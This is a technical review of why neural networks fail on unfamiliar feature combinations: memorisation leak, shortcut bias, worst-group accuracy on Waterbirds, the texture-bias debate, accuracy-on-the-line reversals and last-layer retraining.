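The answer of 4/7 instead of 2 is an example of what Lippl and Stachenfeld call memorisation leak. Many sets of weights fit the training data, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. This set usually spreads weight across every part of the representation that helps fit the data, including the parts that respond to whole combinations. In the example, the green circle's target of −2 splits into −4/7 for "green", −4/7 for "circle" and −6/7 for "green circle". The −6/7 contributes nothing to any other picture. The model has learned the right rule but has also partly memorised the training data, which weakens the rule on new combinations.

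Lippl and Stachenfeld calculate the size of the leak for a family of addition tasks. Each component stands for a number, and the target is the sum of two numbers. The training data contain every pair that includes at least one of p chosen numbers. If both the chosen numbers and the full set average zero, the answer for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

S is the salience of a single component, meaning its share of the representation. With the extra 1 in the coloured-shape example, colour, shape and the whole combination each have a salience of 1/3. Without it, colour and shape each have a salience of 1/2, so m is 1 and nothing leaks.

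Suppose the numbers run from −4 to 4, training covers only pairs that include 0, and S is 0.4. Then m is 2/3, and the model's answer for 3 + 4 is about 4.7. If training covers pairs that include any of four chosen numbers, m rises to 8/9. Within this family of tasks, it makes no difference whether the new pairs lie between the chosen numbers or beyond them.

The design of a network affects S. In random ReLU networks, adding layers eventually moves all the salience to whole combinations. The network then works like a lookup table, which can store any training set but cannot generalize beyond it.

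### Shortcut bias

If only shape matters, colour should not affect the model's answer for the red square. Yet that answer, 2/7, is the sum of 10/21 for "square" and −4/21 for "red". "Red" has a negative value because the only red picture in training was a circle. The model can get two of the three training pictures right by colour alone, treating green as square and red as circle, and it can memorise the third. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this tendency shortcut bias. It differs from simplicity bias because colour is no easier to use than shape in this example.

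Removing the red circle from the training data raises the model's answer for the red square from 2/7 to 1/2, so including this correctly labelled picture made the model less sure of the right answer.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) used the same comparison as a test in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. One feature determined the label and the other was a distractor. They trained some models on two groups of examples with the same distractor value, and others on those two groups plus a third with a new distractor value. Both sets of models then classified a fourth group, which neither had seen. People usually take the third group as evidence that the distractor doesn't matter, so they judge by the other feature.

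On points in a plane, a linear classifier also did equally well in both conditions. A Gaussian process, a kernel method in which nearby training points have the most influence, did much worse with the additional group. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones were closer to the Gaussian process. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that training sets with the same correlation between the two features could lead to different answers on the missing group. Predicting what a model will do with a new combination therefore requires knowing both the strength of the spurious correlation and which combinations the model was trained on.

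### A solvable task that models still fail

Lippl and Stachenfeld's context-dependence task separates what a kernel model can represent from what it learns. The task is like sorting pictures of coloured shapes into a left or right bin, where each picture comes with an instruction to sort by colour or by shape. Three of the six colours belong in the left bin and three in the right, and the six shapes are divided the same way. In the hardest version, the training data leave out every picture whose colour belongs on the right and whose shape belongs on the left, and the model is tested on those pictures.

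A sum of values can solve this task, because every instruction appeared in training with every colour and every shape. For example, the value for the pair "sort by colour" and "red" can point to red's bin, while the value for "sort by colour" and "square" is zero. With "sort by shape", the pair with "square" points to the square's bin and the pair with "red" is zero. Only the pairing of colour and shape is new, and the rule doesn't use that pairing.

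A small change would make the task unsolvable for these models. Suppose two instructions, "sort by colour" and "sort by hue", meant the same thing, and red never appeared with the second. The model would have no value for that pair, but a person who realised the instructions were synonyms could still give the right answer.

Even on the solvable version, many kernel models scored 0%. Of the 27 combinations of colour and shape in the training data, 18 have a colour that belongs on the left, and 18 have a shape that belongs on the right. A model can get two thirds of the training data right by answering "left" whenever the instruction is to sort by colour and "right" whenever it is to sort by shape. This shortcut is always wrong on the missing pictures. The models that failed gave large weights to the instruction alone and to the full combination of all three components, so they had learned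 the shortcut and memorised its exceptions.

Each kernel model scored either 100% or 0%, depending on its representation. In the hardest version, a model succeeded only if pairs of components were salient enough compared with single components. Many more models succeeded in a version with only four missing combinations of colour and shape, where the shortcut is right for 18 of 32 combinations. A small design choice, such as the number of layers, can therefore determine whether a model learns the rule or the shortcut, but only if the training data favour the shortcut.

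### How closely trained networks follow the theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on networks that, unlike kernel models, can change their representations during training. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs. Each input combined two or three images, either overlaid or shifted apart, and each image's category served as a component.

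The test for additivity fitted a sum of values for components and previously seen combinations to each network's answers. In the context task, this sum generally accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the convolutional networks' answers, though the fit was worse when the digits were close together. The fit was also very good for the other networks on new combinations. The design of these networks does not force them to add values in this way.

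The networks also showed both failures. On new pairs in the addition task, the convolutional networks' answers were close to a straight-line function of the correct sums but too small, as expected from memorisation leak. The answers were larger when there were more training combinations and when the images were further apart, which makes a convolutional network respond less to whole combinations. Residual networks and vision transformers showed the same pattern with more noise, though the distance between images had only a slight effect on the transformers. All three types of network scored below chance on the missing combinations in the hardest version of the context task, but above chance in the easier versions.

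The theory predicts exact values less well. The salience of single components changed substantially while the convolutional networks trained, so these were not really kernel models, and the size of the leak did not follow the formula. The theory also predicts that it makes no difference whether new pairs lie between the known numbers. This prediction failed for simpler ReLU networks, which added every new pair correctly when trained on pairs that included −4 or 4.

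Another test used 1,800 existing models trained to describe pictures by separate factors, such as shape and position. Their representations matched the similarity assumption poorly, scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is roughly no match. Sums of values still described the models' average answers fairly well, and none of the models solved transitive equivalence systematically. However, salience no longer predicted the size of their errors. The additive form of the answers therefore seems to hold more widely than the formulas for the errors.

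### Networks that change their representations

How closely a network's learning matches a kernel model depends partly on the network's starting weights. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) explains that a kernel model describes learning exactly when the starting weights are large, as it does when the network is very wide. Networks that start with small weights change their representations much more.

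Lippl and Stachenfeld compared large and small starting weights on transitive equivalence, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. Networks with large starting weights learned the training pairs but failed on new ones, as the theory requires. Networks whose starting weights were a million times smaller solved the task. Training from small weights favours using few distinct features, so one hidden unit came to handle several matching pairs. Its weights were the same for A, B and C, so it also responded correctly to the pair A and C, which it had never received. Convolutional networks did something similar on images of digits, but only when the digits were far enough apart.

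These networks still failed the hardest version of the context task, for the same reason as the kernel models. Learning new features therefore removed the limit on which tasks a network could solve, but it did not remove the network's shortcut bias.

Two other works support parts of this account. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on why deep learning works, finds that kernel models also fall short on tasks with several levels of structure, and that depth helps a network on these tasks only if its representation adapts to the data. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) studies linear networks on tasks where relations are additive. It proposes that the same learning process can produce gradual generalisation, sudden inference or lasting failure, depending on how the training evidence is organised. If so, learning a solvable task requires the right selection of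 examples as well as a suitable network.

### More images or more combinations

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, directly tested the effect of the choice of training examples. They trained convolutional networks to identify both a car's model and the angle it was viewed from. Five car models and five ranges of angles gave 25 combinations. They held out five, chosen so that each car model and each range of angles appeared in exactly one of them. They trained networks on increasing numbers of the other 20 combinations, while keeping the total number of images the same.

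Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on combinations missing from their training data. They did somewhat worse on new images of familiar combinations, because the same number of training images had to cover more variety. A developer who tested only on familiar combinations would have preferred the less varied training set. The improvement on missing combinations also appeared in several other datasets and types of network, although accuracy on car model and on angle did not always rise individually.

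Training one network for the car model and another for the angle also helped considerably with combinations missing from the training data. On combinations seen in training, a single network with shared layers was equally good or slightly better. Doubling the width of the shared network made little difference, so extra units do not explain the advantage of separate networks.

Madan and colleagues attribute accuracy on unseen combinations to specialised units, which respond to one car model from any angle or to one angle whatever the car. They scored each unit by how strongly it preferred one category and how little its response to that category varied with the other feature. The scores and the accuracy on unseen combinations both rose with the number of training combinations, and both were higher in separate networks. This fits the theory, since a unit that responds to a car model from every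 angle will respond the same way when that model appears in a new combination. But the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers did not alter the units to see whether accuracy changed.

Uselis and colleagues asked whether more data could make up for a lack of variety. Their networks had to identify two features of an object, such as a digit and its colour. When each feature had three values, and each value appeared in training in two of its three possible pairings, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar pairings, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on unfamiliar ones. The drop was much smaller for some features, such as orientation in one dataset, where accuracy fell by only 3%.

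The researchers then gave each value only one pairing and increased the number of training images fourfold. Accuracy on new pairings remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a model cannot learn from any number of such images which property makes a digit a 3. The result shows that more images of the same pairings cannot supply this information, but it doesn't show that more data is useless when the pairings vary.

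Varying the pairings had a much larger effect, and the networks passed through three phases as the share of pairings in training grew:

- **Below about 10%:** accuracy on new pairings was no better than chance. Even a probe trained on every pairing could not reliably read the features from the network's representation.
- **From 25% to 75%:** the probe could read the features perfectly, but the network's own accuracy on new pairings was only 60–80%.
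- **Above 75%:** accuracy on new pairings exceeded 90% in most datasets.

These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test pairings. Covering three quarters of all combinations is also unrealistic for natural images, as the gaps in LAION-400M suggest.

*CompoWorld* (2026) made a similar comparison for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It trained one copy of a language model on 1,000 recorded attempts at tasks in single simulated environments, and another on 1,000 attempts in environments combined from several. The number of environments was the same. Training on combined environments raised the score from 12.8 to 33.3 on a test called AutomationBench, and from 9.6 to 17.5 on a banking test. Training on single environments left the model slightly worse on the banking test than before training. But the combined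 tasks were also more complex, so the new combinations may not account for all of the improvement.

### Representations that add up

In the third phase, the networks' representations had become close to linearly factored. The representation of a red square was roughly one pattern for "red" plus another for "square", so changing red to green changed the representation in about the same way for every shape. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is perfectly factored and its patterns are sufficiently independent of one another, a linear readout trained on two pairings per value can classify every new pairing.

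This is consistent with Lippl and Stachenfeld's finding that models can fail even when their inputs are perfectly factored, because the two cases differ in what comes after the factored representation. A linear readout keeps the representation factored, as in the coloured-shape example without the extra 1. Further nonlinear layers add responses to whole combinations, which make memorisation leak and shortcut bias possible.

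Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result in the opposite direction. For two features with two values each, their conditions amount to training a linear readout on three of the four combinations, as in the coloured-shape example. If the readout always classifies the missing combination correctly, and gives every picture the same probabilities whichever three combinations it trained on, then the representation must be factored, and the change from green to red must be at right angles to the change from circle to square. The researchers describe the requirement of identical probabilities as an idealisation, and a model could classify every new combination correctly without meeting it.

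Existing image models partly meet this ideal. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, a sum of one pattern per feature value accounted for 40–60% of the relevant variation in the representations, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. When the researchers trained readouts on 10% of all combinations, models with more factored representations were also more accurate on unseen combinations. Better training might improve both factoring and accuracy, so this does not show that factoring causes the accuracy.

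The theory also describes each image by a single list of feature values, without recording which object has which feature. If a model represented a scene by adding up the patterns for its colours and shapes, the sum would carry no more information than that list. Factoring therefore helps with a single unfamiliar object but does not solve the binding problem.

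## Measuring failure on unfamiliar input

An ordinary test can hide a model's reliance on a spurious feature, because the test set usually contains the same correlation as the training set. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination of label and spurious feature reveals this reliance.

Suppose 95% of the test examples are in the majority groups, red squares and green circles, and a model gets 99% of them right. The other 5% are in the minority groups, green squares and red circles, and the model gets 40% of each group right. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% = 96.05%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. A model that scored 95% on every group would have a lower average but make only a twelfth as many mistakes on the minority groups.

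Group accuracies can also be used to predict average accuracy when the mixture of groups changes. If the minority groups made up half of the examples, the first model's average would fall to 69.5%, while the second's would stay at 95%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), where the practice of reporting worst-group accuracy began, considered every possible mixture of a fixed set of groups. Accuracy is lowest when every example comes from the worst group, so changing the group sizes alone cannot push it below the worst-group accuracy. It can still fall lower if the examples within a group change, for example if the new green squares are more smudged than the old ones.

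The test works only if someone names the spurious feature in advance. If the tester divides the pictures by colour but the model relies on position, every group may score well. A low score can have several causes. The model may give the outline too little weight, or it may never have learned to detect outlines, and researchers use probes or retrain the last layer to investigate which. The group may also contain harder pictures. Comparing two groups with the same label shows the effect of the spurious feature more clearly. If a model gets 60% of green squares and 62% of red squares right, colour is not its main problem. Binding errors need separate measures.

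Accuracy figures for small groups are noisy. An accuracy of 40% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Reporting the lowest of several noisy figures also exaggerates the problem. If four groups each have a true accuracy of 90% and 100 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87%.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by placing birds from one photo collection on backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

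The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in the ordinary way and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss at the time. They also tried to keep the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more strongly or by stopping the training early.

| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
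|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Average accuracy differed by about 4 points across the versions, while worst-group accuracy differed by almost 80. The version with the lowest average accuracy had the highest worst-group accuracy.

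Accuracy on the training images would have been no better a guide. With standard settings, ordinary training produced a network that correctly classified every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60% of new images in the worst group. This also explains why group DRO needed the stronger penalty or early stopping. Once a network fits every training image, no group has any loss left to reduce. On the celebrity portraits, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group with standard settings. With early stopping, group DRO scored 88.3%.

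*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the groups in Waterbirds occur in different proportions in the training and test sets, so a plain average over the test images does not estimate accuracy on the training distribution.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) later compared 22 methods, and the highest worst-group accuracy any of them reached on Waterbirds was 87.0%. Bell and colleagues chose the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels for those images. A developer without such labels should expect lower scores.

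Worst-group accuracy does not cover changes in the contents of a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this case by altering the mix of bird species within the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset, and most existing methods did notably worse. One of them, PDE, had slightly outscored the paper's own method on the original images, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change. Some of the original Waterbirds labels are also wrong, and the paper reports separate results for a corrected version.

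Approximate groups can be good enough for training. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on the celebrity portraits, the spurious feature was gender, but they trained with group DRO using labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But they could measure this improvement only because they had the original groups for the test data.

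### Cue conflicts and the texture debate

A cue-conflict test uses inputs in which two features suggest different answers, and records which feature the model's answer follows. The green square in the painter's pictures is a natural example. Researchers can also create conflicts artificially. These inputs may have no right answer, in which case the test measures only which feature the model relies on more.

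*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos and colleagues (2018), reports the best-known test of this kind. It compared people with convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The researchers used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a boat's shape with a chair's texture. The dataset covers about 49,000 trials with 97 people. People mostly answered by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered by texture. A network of the same design could learn to use shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. The networks' reliance on texture became a standard example of a shortcut, and Ye and colleagues still list it as one in their 2026 survey.

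*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the result. The textures in those pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that seemed to follow texture may have followed those instead. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled a larger area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also object to the forced choice, because a model may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing that cue on ordinary images.

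They therefore suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the patches, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, and the people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

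| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when image patches were shuffled, even though shuffling preserves most of the texture. This suggests that texture alone was not enough for it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance. However, another modern network, EfficientNet, kept only 24% of its accuracy, so modern training does not always have this effect.

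Comparing the columns of this table is risky because the alterations were not equally strong. On a scale where the original picture scores 1, the researchers measured about 0.52 for the texture that remained after filtering, but only 0.18 for the shape that remained after 6 × 6 shuffling. A network could do worse on shuffled pictures because shuffling removes more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the patches, so the researchers drew the edges from an 8 × 8 grid onto unshuffled pictures as a control. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these and 0.07 on shuffled ones, so the edges might account for about half of the drop in score.

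Comparing the rows is safer, because people and networks classified the same altered pictures. People lost about 2% of their accuracy when texture was reduced, while the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. This suggests that the network depended on texture more than people did, which supports part of the 2018 result.

Conflict and suppression tests can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose texture and shape each identify the object in every ordinary picture, and a readout gives texture a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 2. When the two conflict, the answer follows texture. But if the tester removes texture, shape still gives the right answer, so the suppression test finds no dependence on texture. Burgert and colleagues partly dealt with this by suppressing two features at once in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture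 remained, and very low when only colour remained. The alterations differ in strength, which affects this comparison too.

Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Texture may well be a core feature for telling farmland from housing. Neither kind of test can show that a feature is spurious, because whether it is spurious depends on where the model will be used.

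### Accuracy on the line

Researchers can also look for spurious correlations without naming a feature, by comparing many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. The points lay close to a rising line for satellite images, wildlife photographs, variants of ImageNet and several other datasets. The pattern held across network designs, training settings and amounts of training data. Researchers make the relation straight by converting each accuracy to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2.

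Models can follow this line and still cope badly with a shift, since every model could lose 30 points without changing the order. But many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A model that relies more on a spurious feature should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data, which would make the line slope downwards.

Miller and colleagues found that the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported that with a more varied selection of models, some real datasets showed other patterns, including a negative correlation.

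Accuracy on shifted data can rise with accuracy on familiar data even as accuracy on exceptions falls. Suppose model A gets 90% of typical pictures and 60% of exceptions right, while model B gets 96% of typical pictures and 50% of exceptions right. If exceptions make up 5% of the familiar data and 20% of the shifted data, A scores 88.5% on the familiar data and 84.0% on the shifted data, while B scores 93.7% and 86.8%.

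### Searching for subsets where the line reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method for finding such exceptions when nobody has labelled them (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). For each dataset, they trained 710 to 4,200 models on the familiar data and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of a chosen size on which the models that were best on familiar data did worst.

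There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The method instead gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

The correlation is between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the weighted examples. S is the target subset size, and λ sets the penalty for deviating from it. The weights end up close to 0 or 1, which gives a definite subset.

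For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for a reversal. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not how far apart their scores are.

| Shifted test set | Size of reversed subset | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
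| Online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray subset contains more than half of the test set. Salaudeen and colleagues report that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, but this does not hold for the subsets of sketches and of slides from hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive. A few models with extreme scores may have produced those two reversals.

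### Could the search create the reversal?

A search for the lowest possible correlation might find a negative one in pure noise. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose the best settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If the negative correlation came from accidental errors by the first group of models, it should have disappeared in the last group. It did not, so there are examples on which models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse. For the chest X-rays, the negative correlation also persisted, though it was weaker, when the models used for selection and testing came from different families of network.

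However, the researchers did not hold out any examples. Every correlation in the table comes from the examples the search selected, so it is unknown whether similar new X-rays would also show a reversal.

The size of a subset can also mislead, because the overall relation can reverse in a subset without reversing for every example in it. Suppose that for every point a model gains on familiar data, it loses 3 points on one tenth of the shifted examples and gains 1 point on the rest. The search can then add almost three ordinary examples for every reversed one before the relation in the subset turns positive. The resulting subset would contain nearly 40% of the shifted examples, although only 10% reverse.

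Other checks tested simpler explanations for the reversals. Random subsets kept a positive correlation, usually a strong one except in very small subsets, so using fewer examples does not reverse the correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversals either. Choosing the examples that CLIP represented as least like the familiar data also did not reproduce them.

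Wrong labels are harder to rule out. A better model more often gives the true answer to a mislabelled example, which the test counts as a mistake. One result makes this less likely to be the main explanation. The researchers tested models that link images and text, without training them on the familiar data. Among these models, those that did better on the familiar data also did better on the selected examples, with correlations of at least 0.62. Wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores here too. But these models may already have encountered the datasets, which are mostly public, and this weakens the evidence.

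*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to the training data of Coloured MNIST. With few wrong labels, models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, but with many wrong labels the relation reversed. The relation stayed positive if training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. A reversal may therefore require memorised label errors as well as a spurious feature.

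It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, although the researchers selected each one separately. The chest X-ray subset differed modestly from the full set in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and the share of patients in a category of pleural conditions (68% compared with 61%). For the photographs, the researchers used language models to describe what set the selected examples apart. The models produced phrases such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", but the researchers found the descriptions unreliable.

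In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim that accuracy on the line can be an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. The evidence supports this well. It gives weaker support to the further claim that spurious correlations cause the reversals, because the method identifies examples but not the feature responsible.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Even when researchers agree on worst-group accuracy as the measure, the choice of dataset can change which method looks best. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. In those results, DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. When Bell and colleagues ran their own tests on Waterbirds, LISA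 came first.

They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem. To judge similarity, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model)]

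Both probabilities are for the worst group in the test set. The reweighted model is the same network trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which makes the spurious feature less useful. A high K means that reweighting helps a lot on the worst group. On altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when the researchers strengthened the link between bird and background, and fell when they obscured the background with noise.

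K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Reweighting therefore worsens the model's fit to the worst group in NICO++, so a spurious correlation is probably not the main reason NICO++ is difficult. The results may differ because the two benchmarks measure different things.

By these standards, some common benchmarks are poor tests of reliance on spurious features. ImageNetBG, which tests the effect of backgrounds, fails all three requirements. After ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues also used, meets the first two requirements but not the third. The conclusion that MultiNLI fails the third is less certain, because it relies on comparisons among only about ten datasets and assumes that K captures what a benchmark should measure.

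Four methods, including group DRO and simple reweighting, did consistently well across the benchmarks. For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. Compared with choosing the method with the best average score across all the benchmarks, this gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets. The gains were small, at 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 0.6 on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world. On MetaShift, which contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the recommended method scored 3.6 points lower.

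## Is the reliable feature missing or ignored?

A model that calls most green squares circles may have failed to encode the outline, or it may have encoded the outline but given it too little weight. Low worst-group accuracy is consistent with either failure. The distinction matters for repair because a new readout can correct bad weights but cannot supply a feature that the rest of the network never encoded.

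The network turns a picture into a representation z, and the readout computes a weighted sum w·z. The core feature is missing if no weights w give good accuracy on every group. It is ignored, or at least underweighted, if some w would give that accuracy but training produced a different w. Uselis and colleagues found both problems in their networks, which lacked the features when training covered very few of the possible pairings and underweighted them when it covered about half.

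To find out whether the reliable feature is missing or ignored, researchers freeze the representation and train a new readout on balanced data, in which every group is the same size and the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. For the colour-led classifier with weights of 1.4 on outline and 2.9 on colour, the best new weights are 1.4 and 0, which raise accuracy on randomly coloured shapes from 50% to 80%. If the representation had no outline unit, no new weights could do better than 50%.

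### Retraining the readout

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran this test on four benchmarks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method is the one called DFR in Bell and colleagues' benchmark comparison. They trained a network normally, discarded its last layer, and used the remaining layers to turn held-out examples into lists of numbers. They then drew a random subset with groups of equal size and fitted a new linear readout to it, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. They did this for ten such subsets and averaged the weights.

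In a second version, they trained the network without the minority groups and used those groups only to fit the new readout. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both versions. The online comments are labelled toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. In MultiNLI's sentence pairs, the spurious feature is the presence of words like "never".

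| Benchmark | Ordinary network | New readout | Network trained without minority groups | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Celebrity portraits | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The new readouts scored within about 3 points of group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels. Even a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land contained nearly everything needed to recognise one. It could not have learned this from the balanced data alone, since worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% when the researchers retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds data.

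The image networks had already trained on ImageNet, and the text networks on books and Wikipedia. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, retraining the readout raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%. A new readout on a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7%. The Waterbirds result for the pretrained network therefore mostly shows that training with a spurious correlation did not erase bird features the network already had.

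The celebrity portraits are better evidence that a network can learn a core feature despite a shortcut. A network trained on them from random weights reached 85.0% with a new readout, while the ImageNet network without further training reached 73.1%. The portrait collection is also far larger than Waterbirds.

A new readout can recover less of the reliable feature when exceptions to the spurious correlation are rarer in training. In a five-class version of Coloured MNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often colour matched the label in training. At 95%, a new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. At 99.5%, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 80.4%, and at 100%, from 0% to 77.3%. With few or no exceptions, the representation seems to have lacked some information about shape, as we would expect if the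 colour cue reduces the training signal for shape.

Texture is another case in which the readout explains only part of the problem. An ImageNet network classified 21.4% of the cue-conflict pictures by shape. Retraining its readout on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so the new readout closed only about a fifth of the gap.

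### When the test fails

A readout can also fail to recover when the feature is present. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately made the data scarce. In one task, a network had to tell dark squares from bright ones when the background's brightness matched the label in 98% of the pictures. It had only 800 training pictures, eight in each minority group. The network classified all the training pictures correctly but scored 1.8% on new pictures from the worst group.

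Retraining the last layer on 32 of the training pictures, eight from each group, raised worst-group accuracy to only 4.8%. Training the same layer of the same network on generated counterexamples raised it to 88.3%, so the network had encoded the brightness of the square, even though the first result alone might suggest it had not.

An image generator made the counterexamples by altering each picture until the network changed its answer. A second classifier, standing in for a human expert, then checked whether the correct label had changed. If the label had not changed, the altered picture was added to the training set with its original label. Many of these pictures had the rare combinations of square and background, which greatly increased the number of minority examples.

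The 32 pictures had little effect because the network already classified them correctly. Delzer and Bender continued training the old readout instead of fitting a new one, so the loss was almost zero from the start and the weights barely moved. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem by using held-out examples. Delzer and Bender also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct simple features like brightness, but the 88.3% result is evidence against this explanation for the squares.

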